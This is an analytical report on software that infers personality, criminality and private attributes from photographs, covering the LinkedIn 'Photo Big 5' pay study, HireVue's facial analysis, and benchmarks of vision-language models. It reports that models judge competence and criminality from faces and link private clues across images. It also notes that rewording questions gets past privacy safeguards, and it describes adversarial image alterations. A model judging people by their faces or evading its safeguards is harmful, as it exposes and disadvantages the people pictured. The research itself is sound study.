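The police bring in 100 men whichever row is correct. If Kosinski and Wang are right about the power of such software, it exposes a large share of the gay men, but if their critics are right, most of the men in custody are straight, and some may be unable to prove it. The AUC affects which men suffer and how many of them the police have identified correctly, but no AUC is a reason to allow the search. Leuner adds that the mere belief that a government can do this is enough to frighten people, which is true even if the software doesn't work.

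*The Criminality From Face Illusion* makes a similar point about cameras that the Chinese company Hikvision advertised as able to distinguish Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, from Han Chinese. That classification relies on visible differences and may well work, making it easier to track people. A camera that claimed to identify criminals would not work, and police would pursue innocent people because of it. The paper also predicts commercial demand for software that claims to detect criminals, especially from service companies that want to cut hiring costs and worry about crime at work.

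The stakes are lower at Ilse's firm, but both correct and incorrect inferences can still harm her. If the software correctly infers that she votes conservative and her manager dislikes conservatives, she loses a promotion because of something she never told him. She can also lose it if the software wrongly infers that she is careless, and that error is hard to correct. When a file attributes another woman's insolvency to her, Ilse can point to the different address or date of birth, but no document would show how conscientious she is.

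## The study that scored 96,000 business graduates from their LinkedIn photos

Guenzel and colleagues scored the personalities of almost 97,000 business graduates from their LinkedIn portraits, as Ilse Varnholt's employer might score hers. They used the retrained version of Kachur and colleagues' face model and compared the scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", with the graduates' careers. The portraits came from profiles that also list a work history, so each score belonged to an identifiable person.

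The team circulated a draft in March 2025 and published a revised version in 2026 through the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The detailed pay figures are from the draft.

### The graduates and their data

The profiles came from Revelio Labs, a company that has collected nearly everything on LinkedIn, including many profile pictures. Guenzel and colleagues selected people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of 110 leading American business schools between 2000 and 2023 and had started a job that year or the next. That gave them 235,930 people, 146,326 of them with a picture. The face model rejected a quarter of the pictures, for reasons such as uneven light or a face that was too small. After the team dropped graduates whose first job was abroad, 96,909 remained, 70,593 men and 26,316 women.

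Revelio estimates the graduates' pay without knowing their actual salaries. Its statistical model uses job title, company, location, experience and seniority, and draws on job advertisements and visa applications, among other sources. Two graduates with the same title at the same bank in the same city will get much the same estimate, even if one negotiated a far better salary. A "pay gap" in this study therefore means that some people hold better-paid kinds of jobs.

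Other programs classified each graduate's race from their face and name, rated their attractiveness, estimated their age in the picture, and checked the photo for blur, glasses, smiles and retouching. With the five personality scores and the estimated salary, the team had about ten inferred attributes for each graduate.

### Pay and the "desirable" personality

The team then fitted a regression, separately for men and women:

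log(pay) = b₁O + b₂C + b₃E + b₄A + b₅N + controls + error

The letters stand for the Big Five photo scores, measured in standard deviations. Because the formula uses the logarithm of pay, each b is roughly the percentage change in predicted pay when that score rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same. With all the main controls, b for men is +1.7% for extraversion and −0.6% for openness. Marek Solvane, an invented graduate, scores one standard deviation above average on extraversion, one below on openness and average on the rest. His predicted salary is 2.3% higher than that of an otherwise identical man with average scores on all five. Few men have this combination, though, because the extraversion and openness photo scores correlate at 0.74.

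Guenzel and colleagues calculated the part of each person's predicted pay that was based on personality, then compared the highest fifth with the lowest to get a single figure. They call the personalities of the highest fifth "desirable". The table shows how the gap changed as they added controls.

| What the regression accounts for | Gap, men | Gap, women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
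| + race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| + attractiveness and features of the photo | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| + age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| + business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| + occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Controlling for attractiveness and for photo features such as blur, glasses and smiles removed more than half of the men's gap. Much of what the personality scores had predicted apparently reflected how good the man or his photo looked.

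"Desirable" scores are simply those the regression links to higher pay, so in the first row of the table the desirable man has a high photo score for agreeableness, while the desirable woman has a low one. Defined this way, the gap can't be negative, and even five columns of random numbers would produce one. The gap from random numbers would typically be about 6s/√n, where n is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of pay, roughly 0.5 here. That comes to 1% for the men and 2% for the women, so the gaps of 4.3% and 4.7% are unlikely to be due to chance.

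Some of the smaller results are less reliable. Guenzel and colleagues report a gap of 2.4% in women's pay growth over five years, which is about what random numbers would give in a sample of that size. They also repeated the analysis on students from a few top schools to show that grades and test scores don't explain the link with pay. The gap among women in this group was 16%, but random numbers would typically produce a gap of about 20% in a sample of only 217 women. None of the five traits was a statistically significant predictor for these women.

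### How large the effect is

Guenzel and colleagues write in their 2026 summary that the photo scores predict careers about as well as race, attractiveness and educational background do, but the 2025 figures support only part of this.

For men, the gap between the top and bottom fifths is almost as large for attractiveness (3.9%) as for personality scored from photos (4.3%). The draft compares the 4.3% with 1.4% for attractiveness and calls the latter substantially smaller, but the 1.4% is the effect of one standard deviation, and the averages of the top and bottom fifths of a bell curve are 2.8 standard deviations apart. For women, the gap is larger for the photo scores than for attractiveness, at 4.7% against 2.0%.

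The comparison with race has a similar problem. With the same controls, the average Black man in the sample earned 3.5% less than the average white man, and the average Black woman earned 7.3% less than the average white woman. These are differences between whole groups, whereas the personality gap is between only the top and bottom fifths of the graduates.

The comparison with education is the least convincing. Guenzel and colleagues equate the personality gap with 9 places in the school rankings for men and 12 for women. Each place corresponds to about 0.5% in pay, so pay differs by about 35% between graduates of the 10th-ranked and 80th-ranked schools, eight times the personality gap for men.

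These effects are all small compared with the differences between individual graduates. The middle half of the men had estimated first salaries between $89,009 and $178,774, a factor of two. Given that spread, the men's 8.4% gap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 between the photo prediction and pay, and the women's 11.8% gap corresponds to about 0.08. Someone who used the photo scores to guess which of two graduates earned more would be right 52 times in 100 for two men and 53 times for two women. With the main controls, both figures fall to 51. The top and bottom fifths differ in seniority by less than a tenth of a step on a seven-step scale.

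Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation remains unexplained, but reply that school rank and test scores also explain little and employers use them anyway. Employers do use them, but if school rank explains little, that supports giving it less weight more than it supports adding photographs.

The largest gap is in how long people stayed at their first firm, at 20% for men and 37% for women. These figures don't depend on estimated salaries, but they do depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Someone who stopped using LinkedIn would appear never to have left the firm, and would also have an old photograph. The regression controls for blur and apparent age, but that may not be enough. The gaps in average time per job over the first five years are only about 8% for men and 12% for women.

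### Predicting pay without measuring personality

A score that correlates with an outcome such as pay has predictive power, but it is valid only if it measures the trait it is named after. For example, the price of a graduate's childhood home might well predict pay, but it is not a measure of conscientiousness.

None of the LinkedIn graduates took a personality test for the study. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where two team members work, acknowledges this and points to tests of the model on other data. The technology site Gizmodo called the study part of a growing "AI phrenology portfolio". The closest check is still the survey of business students, which found average correlations of 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women. Guenzel and colleagues reported these results in their February 2025 slides but left them out of the draft a month later. At those correlations,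 the trait as measured by the questionnaire accounts for about 3% of the variation in a photo score.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the pay gap personality could explain. If the photo scores predicted pay only through personality, men's personality would have to correlate with their starting pay at about 0.35 (0.06 ÷ 0.17) before the main controls, which would be a remarkably close link. With the main controls, the required correlation falls to about 0.18, which is easier to believe. So personality could account for the gap that remains after the controls, but probably not for all of the larger gap before them.

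Guenzel and colleagues also see it as a strength that the scores are nearly unrelated to grades and test results, since they then add new information. But a meaningless score would also be unrelated to them. One exception is the photo score for extraversion among women at the top schools, which correlates at −0.30 with the mathematical part of the business school entrance test. Oddly, that is a stronger relationship than the women's photo scores have, on average, with questionnaires on the traits they are named after. Sociable women may really do worse on the test, or both scores may differ between ethnic groups.

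### Employers see the same faces

A photo score could also predict pay because employers discriminate by looks. Recruiters see candidates at interviews, and often see their LinkedIn photos beforehand. The psychologist Alexander Todorov says in a discussion published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that people form an impression of a face within a tenth of a second, and that more time only makes them more confident in it. Dunham (2026), in *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds*, reports that hiring decisions are made in under a minute and have little to do with qualifications.

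If banks like to hire men with broad, cheerful faces, and the model gives such faces high scores for extraversion, the scores will predict who gets the well-paid jobs even if these men are no more outgoing than anyone else. A bank that adopts the software because it predicted well will then be automating banks' existing preference for those faces.

Guenzel and colleagues rely mainly on their controls to answer the discrimination objection, but the controls don't settle it. A gap remains after the regression accounts for attractiveness, so the score is more than a beauty rating. But a face can also look competent, trustworthy or well-off, and the regression includes no measure of these. Its measure of race is imperfect, because the software's categories correlate with what students said about themselves at only 0.51 for Hispanic students and 0.77 for Black students. Guenzel and colleagues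 also treat how others perceive a graduate's personality as beyond the draft's scope, and they leave the reasons for any link between face and personality to other researchers.

The researchers give two arguments that the scores reflect personality. The first is that the results resemble those of questionnaire studies, which link conscientiousness to better schools and extraversion to better job performance. The team set the largest effect in each study to 1, so the comparison can't show whether the effects are similar in absolute size. Even so, the patterns match only partly. Higher photo scores for agreeableness go with better-ranked schools for men but worse-ranked ones for women, and women with higher scores for conscientiousness had slightly slower pay growth.

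The job-matching results that Guenzel and colleagues added in 2026 are more persuasive. Graduates tended to enter occupations that value the traits in their photo scores, and they earned more when their occupation matched their scores. A general preference for handsome people wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would help the same people in every job. But a shared idea of what a salesman or an accountant looks like would produce it, so the results narrow the discrimination objection without removing it.

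### Two photographs, eight years apart

Another objection is that the score depends on the particular picture. To test this, Guenzel and colleagues compared the LinkedIn portraits of 273 people with their photographs from a business school directory, taken about eight years earlier on average. When they fitted a line predicting the LinkedIn score from the directory score, its slope was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the trait. A slope of 1 would mean that differences between people carried over in full. Many directory pictures were in black and white, so colour and lighting can't explain the agreement.

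The draft also reports that the slopes rise to between 0.93 and 0.96 if the line has to pass through zero. These higher slopes provide no evidence, because pairing each graduate's portrait with a stranger's would have given about the same result. The scores average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, and for two unrelated sets of such scores, a line through zero has a slope of 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.12²) = 0.95.

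The team also scored laboratory photographs of 65 people with neutral and joyful expressions. The scores varied less than a third as much between pictures of one person as between people, so smiling affects the score, but less than differences between faces do.

Both tests address the objection about the particular picture fairly well. They don't show whether the score measures personality, because a program that measured nose length would pass them too.

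Because of the eight-year gap, many LinkedIn portraits must be years newer than the first job whose pay they "predict". A well-paid consultant can afford a good photographer and may have learned at work how to look into a camera. Pay may also affect personality. Dolan (2026), in *A bigger paycheck tends to come with personality changes*, describes an analysis of 11 long-running studies with up to 134,515 workers. Rises in pay tended to come before small gains in conscientiousness and emotional stability and slight drops in agreeableness and extraversion, while changes in personality also predicted later changes in pay. An employer would have to score applicants before hiring them, so a test on portraits taken before the first job would better show how well that works.

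### Rejecting people within a group

Guenzel and colleagues describe inferring personality from faces as statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form", because it means judging people by features they can hardly change. They consider the more common worry, that such software will disadvantage women or ethnic minorities, easier to solve, since a developer can program the software to select the same share of every group.

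The effects within each group raise a harder question for the team. Suppose a firm scores 500 white men and 500 Black men and invites the top 100 of each to an interview. The groups have equal success rates, but 800 men have lost their chance because of their faces. The team objects that this violates those men's autonomy and disregards their individuality. It also weakens their reasons to work on themselves, because a man who has become more reliable may look the same. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that there is "a real risk that meaningful personal growth could be overlooked". The changes Dolan describes are small, but they suggest that adults' personalities shift during their careers.

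An applicant can answer a questionnaire for himself and study for better grades, which makes these measures different from the photo score even if, as an employer might answer, using them also means judging people by group averages. The argument about personal growth also depends on the score measuring personality. If it mostly measures something else, as the correlations suggest, the rejected men have an even stronger complaint.

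Interviewers already judge by appearance, but software could make this worse because it gives a photo the same score at every firm, whereas interviewers disagree with one another about faces. If ten interviewers each rejected a fifth of applicants and their judgements were independent, the chance that all ten would reject a given man is about one in 10 million. If ten firms buy the same software and each rejects the lowest fifth, the chance that all ten reject him is one in five. The team presents the stability of the scores as a strength, but it also means that he could expect much the same result eight years later.

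The team says it is not advocating the use of such scores in hiring. Yet in the summary of its 2025 draft, it called them "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", partly because applicants can manipulate a questionnaire more easily than a face. But it conceded in the draft that people might edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery if the technology spread. In the 2026 summary, the team dropped the recommendation and warned of ethical concerns about the technology's growing use.

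### Hiring products that analysed faces

The best-known product came from HireVue, an American company whose software assessed recorded video interviews. According to The Washington Post's *HireVue's AI face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job*, the software scored candidates' facial expressions, eye contact and apparent enthusiasm, and compiled reports for employers. One applicant who didn't get an investment banking job couldn't see her rating, and wondered whether she had looked unfriendly or used too few impressive words. The National listed Unilever, Vodafone and Hilton among hundreds of firms using the system.

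In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission. EPIC cited the company's statements that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each video and could reveal a candidate's "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it would stop relying on facial analysis, and acknowledged the public outcry, according to EPIC (2021).

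The company also gave a technical reason. *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, published by SHRM, the American association of human resources managers, reports that HireVue had already dropped the feature in March 2020. Its own research had found that the analysis of candidates' words had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added significant value. Public criticism gave HireVue a motive to prefer that explanation, though the company also had reason to keep a feature that worked. The finding suggests that a face adds little once an employer has heard the candidate speak. It doesn't directly contradict Guenzel and colleagues, because they scored still portraits and HireVue analysed moving expressions.

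After halting facial analysis, HireVue still used software to assess candidates' intonation and behaviour, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). Vervoe, a smaller vendor of hiring tests, has publicly opposed facial analysis altogether, a position that also helps distinguish it from its competitors. Employers can also use software to test personality without analysing faces. Guenzel and colleagues mention the behavioural tests from Harver, formerly Pymetrics, that Bain, JP Morgan and other large recruiters of MBA graduates have used.

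It is unclear how many employers analysed faces in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 draft says that various firms use AI to evaluate personality, mostly with secret algorithms, and cites a blog post by the vendor Elevatus about gauging personality in video interviews. This is evidence that companies sell such assessments, but it doesn't show how many employers buy them or how much the results depend on faces. The summary of the 2026 version refers to "growing use in industry screening" without naming a product, while Knowledge at Wharton says only that firms could adopt the technology, potentially without people's knowledge or consent. HireVue's candidates knew they were recording a video for an employer, but a firm can score LinkedIn portraits without asking applicants for anything, so they would have no reason to suspect it.

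## What general-purpose AI models infer from a photograph

The LinkedIn study and HireVue's interviews each used software built for a single task. General-purpose vision-language models such as GPT-5 and Gemini accept almost any picture and any question about it. Ilse Varnholt's manager could upload her staff portrait to one of them and ask whether she looks competent.

A model can judge a person's character from her face in a photograph, or it can draw conclusions about her from the rest of the picture. Suppose Ilse posts a photo of her kitchen that shows a local newspaper, a packet of thyroid tablets and a parish newsletter. A model that can read the print could infer roughly where she lives, that she has a thyroid condition and what her religion is.

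Inferences from the scene rest on better evidence than inferences from a face, because people know how the clues got there. Thyroid tablets are usually in a kitchen because somebody in the household takes them, and anyone can check the picture for the packet. The tablets might belong to a visiting aunt, but it is clear what would make the inference wrong. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why a certain jaw shape would be associated with competence, and the correlations between faces and measured traits are weak.

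### Competent faces and criminal faces

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials on four models. In most trials, the model saw two computer-generated faces and had to choose the one that was, for example, more competent. Earlier researchers had collected people's ratings of many faces and worked out which features went with high ratings. They then altered ten base faces along those features in measured steps. Each pair showed two versions of the same base face that differed by 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations.

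The people pictured don't exist, so no choice is correct. The experiments measure how often a model picks the face that the human ratings would predict, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. The odds in the table are the number of expected choices for each unexpected one, and Lehr and colleagues count anything above 4 as a large effect.

| Question | Model | Expected choice | Odds | Pairs 6 SD apart | Pairs 2 SD apart |
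|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is more competent? | GPT-4o | 88% | 7.2 | 98% | 70% |
| | GPT-5 | 94% | 17 | 100% | 84% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 22 | 100% | 87% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 8.1 | 93% | 79% |
| Who is more trustworthy? | GPT-4o | 73% | 2.7 | 97% | 53% |
| Who is the likelier criminal? | GPT-4o | 69% | 2.2 | 91% | 53% |
| Whom should we hire or fund? | GPT-4o | 75% | 3.0 | 89% | 48% |
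| | GPT-5 | 97% | 33 | 100% | 91% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 6.7 | 88% | 77% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 8.4 | 100% | 69% |

The questions about crime asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to run a Ponzi scheme. GPT-4o usually chose the face that people find less trustworthy. The team had first tested a larger set of such questions and dropped those that GPT-4o would not answer, so the result doesn't mean that the model will answer every question of this kind. The questions about hiring and funding concerned a university president, a technology startup and the manager of a retirement portfolio.

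The last column is the most relevant to real applicants. If the features follow a bell curve, roughly one in six random pairs of people differ by 2 or more standard deviations, but only about one in 45,000 differ by 6 or more. On pairs 2 standard deviations apart, GPT-4o's hiring and investment advice followed the stereotype no more often than chance, but GPT-5's followed it 91% of the time. The newer models reason before they answer, but this did not reduce their reliance on looks.

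The team gave the models only the faces, however, and told them to rely on instinct when unsure. Real applicants also submit a CV, and the experiments don't show how much a face would affect a model's judgment if it had the CV too.

Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models exaggerate human bias. From earlier ratings, they estimate that people would pick the expected face in about 63% of the competence trials, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o rated some of the faces one at a time, the altered features explained 81% of the variation in its scores, compared with 4% for human raters. But the human ratings came from many people who disagree with one another, while GPT-4o's ratings all came from one model. A single person who rated the same faces fifty times might also look very consistent. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this uniformity could explain part of the gap. The uniformity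 is itself a problem for an applicant, as it was with the photo scores.

One experiment used photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five that people had rated as nice and five as mean. GPT-4o picked the nicer-looking monkey as more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. Lehr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned general features of a trustworthy face and wasn't just repeating labels from its training data. That may be so, but the trials reused the same ten pictures, which makes them weaker evidence than trials with 150 different monkeys would be.

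The competent-looking faces also tend to look more masculine. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GPT-4o does not prefer male candidates for male-dominated jobs when it gives hiring advice. A preference for competent-looking faces could bring back a bias toward men that GPT-4o's developers had trained out.

### How the impressions get into the models

General-purpose AI models can learn to associate certain faces with traits such as trustworthiness, even though nobody set out to teach them to. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied how this can happen using 43 versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and that developers often use as the image-reading part of larger systems. CLIP converts pictures and text into embeddings, and training makes the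 embeddings of a picture and its caption more similar. If caption writers tend to use friendly words for certain faces, the model learns that association too.

The test used 1,004 artificial faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes. For each face, the team calculated

score = cos(face, caption with the trait) − cos(face, caption with the opposite)

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings. It then correlated the scores with people's average ratings. The table shows the average correlation for models trained on three amounts of data.

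| Attribute | 80 million captioned pictures | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of invisible traits such as trustworthiness and sexuality emerge only in models trained on the largest dataset. Their figures support this for trustworthiness but not for sexuality, where the correlation with human impressions was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset. The correlation for "smart" stopped improving at the middle size, and the correlation for "liberal" fell with more data.

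A better-supported result is that CLIP reproduces an impression more closely when more people share it. The correlation between how much raters agreed on an attribute and how closely CLIP matched their ratings was 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the model family. The number of parameters made no detectable difference. The correlation fits the earlier finding that most of the variation in trustworthiness ratings depends on who is rating. Averaging over 30 raters leaves only what they have in common, and training on captions by millions of strangers presumably does the same.

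Lehr and colleagues think their models more likely learned the bias from text, since people's faces influence what others write about them. CLIP's results show that a model can learn the bias from captioned pictures alone, though a model trained on both text and captioned pictures could learn it from either.

### The same person with a beauty filter

General-purpose models also respond to attractiveness, which Guenzel and colleagues had to control for in the LinkedIn study. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used portraits of 462 people in identical clothes with neutral expressions, and paired each with a version altered by a popular selfie app's beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less so. The team gave seven open models one picture at a time and asked 91 either-or questions, such as whether the person was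 confident or insecure. It put each question in four different orders to cancel out any preference for the first option, and collected about 7 million answers.

On average, the beauty filter changed a model's answers by more than chance would explain on 84% of the questions. The share was 93% on the 33 questions that set a good trait against a bad one, and the filtered face nearly always got the good trait. With 462 faces in each set, even a fairly small shift is detectable and counts toward these percentages, so the bias is widespread but not necessarily strong. The filter may also make people look younger or more made up, and the experiment can't separate those effects from attractiveness.

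When Gulati and colleagues asked the models to choose between a typically male and a typically female occupation, the person's gender also affected the answers to 93% of the questions, always in the direction of the stereotype. In five of the seven models, the filter increased gender differences across the full set of questions.

### Linking clues across pictures

Someone who doesn't know whose kitchen it is can learn little about Ilse from her kitchen photo. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well more than 50 models can connect images like this to a person. Its benchmark has 7,414 questions in English and Chinese and covers 36 private attributes in seven categories, including fingerprints, medical records, bank details and travel. Four of its nine tasks test perception, such as reading the name on a document or marking where a number plate is. The other five test linking,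 for which the team invented 40 people and made ten images of each. A model might have to decide whether two images concern the same person, or use a face to identify a place and then the place to identify a name.

| Model | Perception score | Linking score | Linking questions refused | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 0.38 | 0.87 | 1% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.83 | 4% | 87% |
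| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.56 | 39% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 45% | 91% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that linking contributes more to the risk to individuals than perception does. The scores alone don't prove this, because the benchmark's perception and linking halves use different scales. A perception task may require the exact text of a document or outline of a region, while a model that guesses whether two images show the same person will be right half the time. The conclusion also follows partly from the team's definition of risk, which sets the harm close to zero until a model connects an attribute to the right person.

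The definition is still sensible. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital photo that shows a patient's wristband, a room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient on its own, but together they may leave only a few candidates, and an appointment list could then show which of them is the patient. Public facts about a person can be combined in the same way.

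Model size is a poor predictor of this ability. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 0.87 on linking, the same as the 32-billion-parameter version, and it is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, where no company sees the questions. But piecing together information about the benchmark's 40 people was easier than it would be for real people, whose pictures contain more irrelevant detail and often lack the deciding clue. The benchmark also doesn't test agents that search the web for a named person, which would make linking easier.

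### Models against human guessers

Two benchmarks compare models with people, attribute by attribute. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had posted online, then asked models and 60 volunteers to guess facts about the people who made them. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used AI models to invent more than 500 social media users, write their posts and generate matching pictures. Twenty graduate students guessed the attributes of some of these users with the help of search engines and language models.

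| Attribute | Videos: qwen-vl-plus | Videos: people | Invented posts: Gemini | Invented posts: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 75% | 67% | 100 | 100 |
| Age | 39% | 56% | 61 | 22 |
| Occupation | 35% | 30% | 92 | 55 |
| Education | 41% | 38% | 17 | 35 |
| Income | 26% | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| Location | 16% | 31% | 57 | 56 |
| Health | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| Religion | – | – | 55 | 30 |

The figures for the videos are percentages of answers that were right. Those for the posts are scores out of 100.

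Zhang and colleagues call the models "superhuman", which seems inconsistent with the first two columns. The discrepancy arises because the models could answer "unknown", and the percentages exclude those cases. The table uses qwen-vl-plus, a model from Alibaba, because it answered over 90% of the time on everything listed except sex (82%). The volunteers always answered, except on location, which they skipped a third of the time. In this nearly equal comparison, the model is a few points ahead on most attributes and well behind on age and location. Its 26% on income is not far above the 17% expected from random guessing among six income bands.

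The higher accuracy figures come from models that declined to answer in most cases. Zhang and colleagues report 77% accuracy on occupation for GPT-4o mini, which answered in only 3.5% of cases. Their main results list the same model at 45%. Such a model may give a few reliable answers, but its accuracy on them is a poor guide to what it can infer from an average video.

The videos also show that models can rely on stereotypes when they reason from a scene. One model inferred that the person filming was a woman because the camera moved slowly, at a low angle, over stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because nobody else appeared. The models' explanations were unreliable too. When the team covered up objects that models had named as evidence, it found that visible mobile phones, which the models often mentioned, made the guesses worse.

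Li and colleagues ran six models on the posts with and without images, which shows how much the images add to the text. With images, the average score rose from 19 to 93 for sex and from 7 to 44 for age. It rose only from 35 to 43 for health and from 49 to 53 for religion, so most of what the models inferred about health and religion was already in the text. No model scored above 6 on income.

Gemini scored higher than the students on average and took a little over three hours, compared with their eight. The size of its lead is less certain, because the paper reports an average of 54 for Gemini and 37 for the students, but Gemini's twelve published scores average 49. Li and colleagues' invented users may also favour the models. If an image generator expresses "devout" with the most obvious symbol, another model trained on similar pictures will easily recognise it, while real believers may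 not photograph any symbol.

### When several models agree

Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* that checking one model's answer against two others gives little reassurance. They ran three small open models on 8,000 photographs and asked whether each of 67 private attributes was present. For hair colour, for example, this meant whether it was visible, not what colour it was. The models agreed most on age group, gender, hair colour, the presence of spectators and partly visible faces.

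The team then looked at pictures in which all three models saw an attribute that the human annotator had not marked, and checked 50 for each of the five attributes. For age group, the models were right in 64% of these pictures, and the annotator had missed it. For gender, they were right in only 18%. In most of the other gender cases, they had assigned a gender to statues, drawings or dolls. All three models made this mistake on the same pictures, even though they came from different companies.

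Across all 67 attributes, the models rarely missed anything that annotators had marked, but they often reported things the annotators had not. Hrynenko and colleagues suggest using such models to help annotators, which seems reasonable as long as a person checks what the models add. That check may not happen when the output goes into a file on a named person.

### What the models refuse to answer

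Sun and colleagues measured refusals on models from 2025 and earlier. GPT-5 refused about 45% of the linking questions and GPT-4o 39%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL answered nearly all of them. When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 91% of the time, so its low overall score reflects its refusals rather than a lack of ability. It refused 30% of the questions with reasoning set to low and 68% with reasoning set to high. At the medium setting, it refused 43% of the questions in English and 56% in Chinese on the same tasks.

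Refusals were rare, averaging about 3% to 4% across all the models for recognising and extracting private details and 4% to 11% for linking. Newer models may refuse more or less often.

Models seem to have weaker safeguards against questions about a person's character than against questions about identity. GPT-5 picked the more competent-looking face in 524 of Lehr and colleagues' 540 hiring and investment trials, so it apparently refused very few. Gulati and colleagues report that the older GPT-4 often declined to respond to a picture of a single face, which was one reason they tested only open models. Lehr and colleagues think developers have concentrated on well-known problems such as race and gender and missed this lesser-known bias. They suggest keeping facial images out of high-stakes decisions altogether, which would be simpler than training a model to ignore what it has seen.

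Refusals can also deprive blind people of impressions that sighted people form by looking. Wolfe and colleagues recount that Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind people, stopped describing people's faces for a time because of concern about what GPT-4 might say about their gender or emotional state.

A model can refuse only what it recognises as sensitive. Tsaprazlis and colleagues scored 6,736 pictures by how much harm their contents could do in combination, and found that leading models systematically underestimated the risk from several minor clues together. The models did much better when given a written scheme for grading severity. Even so, users can get past the safeguards with simple changes to the wording of a question, according to earlier research cited by Hrynenko and colleagues.

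### Pictures altered to block inference

Another approach is to change the photograph before posting it, so that people see no difference but a model fails. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, do this with a small adjustment to each pixel. Their program looks for the altered picture I′ that minimises

λₚ · Lₚ(I′) + λᵤ · Lᵤ(I′)

on the condition that no pixel changes by more than a set limit. Lₚ is low when the model is likely to answer private questions with something like "don't know". Lᵤ is low when the model is unlikely to say that to harmless questions, such as what is on the table. The two λs set how much each goal counts. At every step, the program works out whether making a pixel slightly brighter or darker would reduce the sum, and adjusts it accordingly.

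Fan and colleagues' method adds a protective pattern to a photograph. On three models, it reduced the share of private questions answered from between 77% and 94% to between 14% and 25%, while the models still answered 89% to 95% of the harmless questions. With parts of the picture masked or replaced instead, the models still answered 61% to 70% of the private questions. But all three models (BLIP2, InstructBLIP and Otter) date from 2023. The method also requires access to a model's inner workings to calculate how its output depends on each pixel. Companies don't give users that access to their commercial models, so the pattern has to be designed on an open model in the hope that it also works on commercial ones.

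There is some evidence that altering a photo can protect it against newer models. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) presents CloakDiff, a method whose changes the owner can later undo. It disrupted the answers of Qwen and InternVL, two families of capable open models, and reduced models' average performance on sensitive attributes by 45%. If that is a relative reduction, a model that had been right 80% of the time would still be right 44% of the time. *Answer It or Not?* (October 2026) proposes alterations that disrupt answers to private questions but keep the picture useful for others. These results are encouraging, but protection that works against one model may not work against the next release. A treated photo can stay online for years, and a stranger who saves it can try again with every new model.

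Removing the clue itself doesn't have this weakness. If Ilse crops the shelf out of her kitchen photo, no later model can read the label on the tablets. She would have to notice the packet first. Li and colleagues suggest that social media platforms should warn people about such details before they post. Tsaprazlis and colleagues have trained a model with 8 billion parameters that grades the risk in a picture almost as well as the leading models, so such a check might be possible without sending the photo to a company.

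## When labels are linked to birth year, region and weight

Cropping a photograph can remove a clue from the image, but not facts already recorded under the person's name. An encyclopaedia gives an actor's year and place of birth, a team roster gives a player's height and weight, and an arrest record can give all of these next to a portrait. Software that has the name can add these facts to the table row that holds the person's personality label. Chen and colleagues matched each celebrity's face to the personality votes for that celebrity, so adding a birth year for each of their 3,308 subjects would take one more lookup.

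Researchers who estimate weight from pictures already use such records. *Digital Scale* (Manichand, Deuber and colleagues, 2025) lists photo collections of 1,026 and 7,211 celebrities, and a study that added 400 pictures of prisoners. MORPH-II, a collection of mugshot-style photographs, includes height and weight for about 70% of its pictures of Black and white people. Anyone who uses a mugshot for its weight entry also learns that the person was arrested. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* points out that American police take the picture when they book someone, whether or not the person committed a crime.

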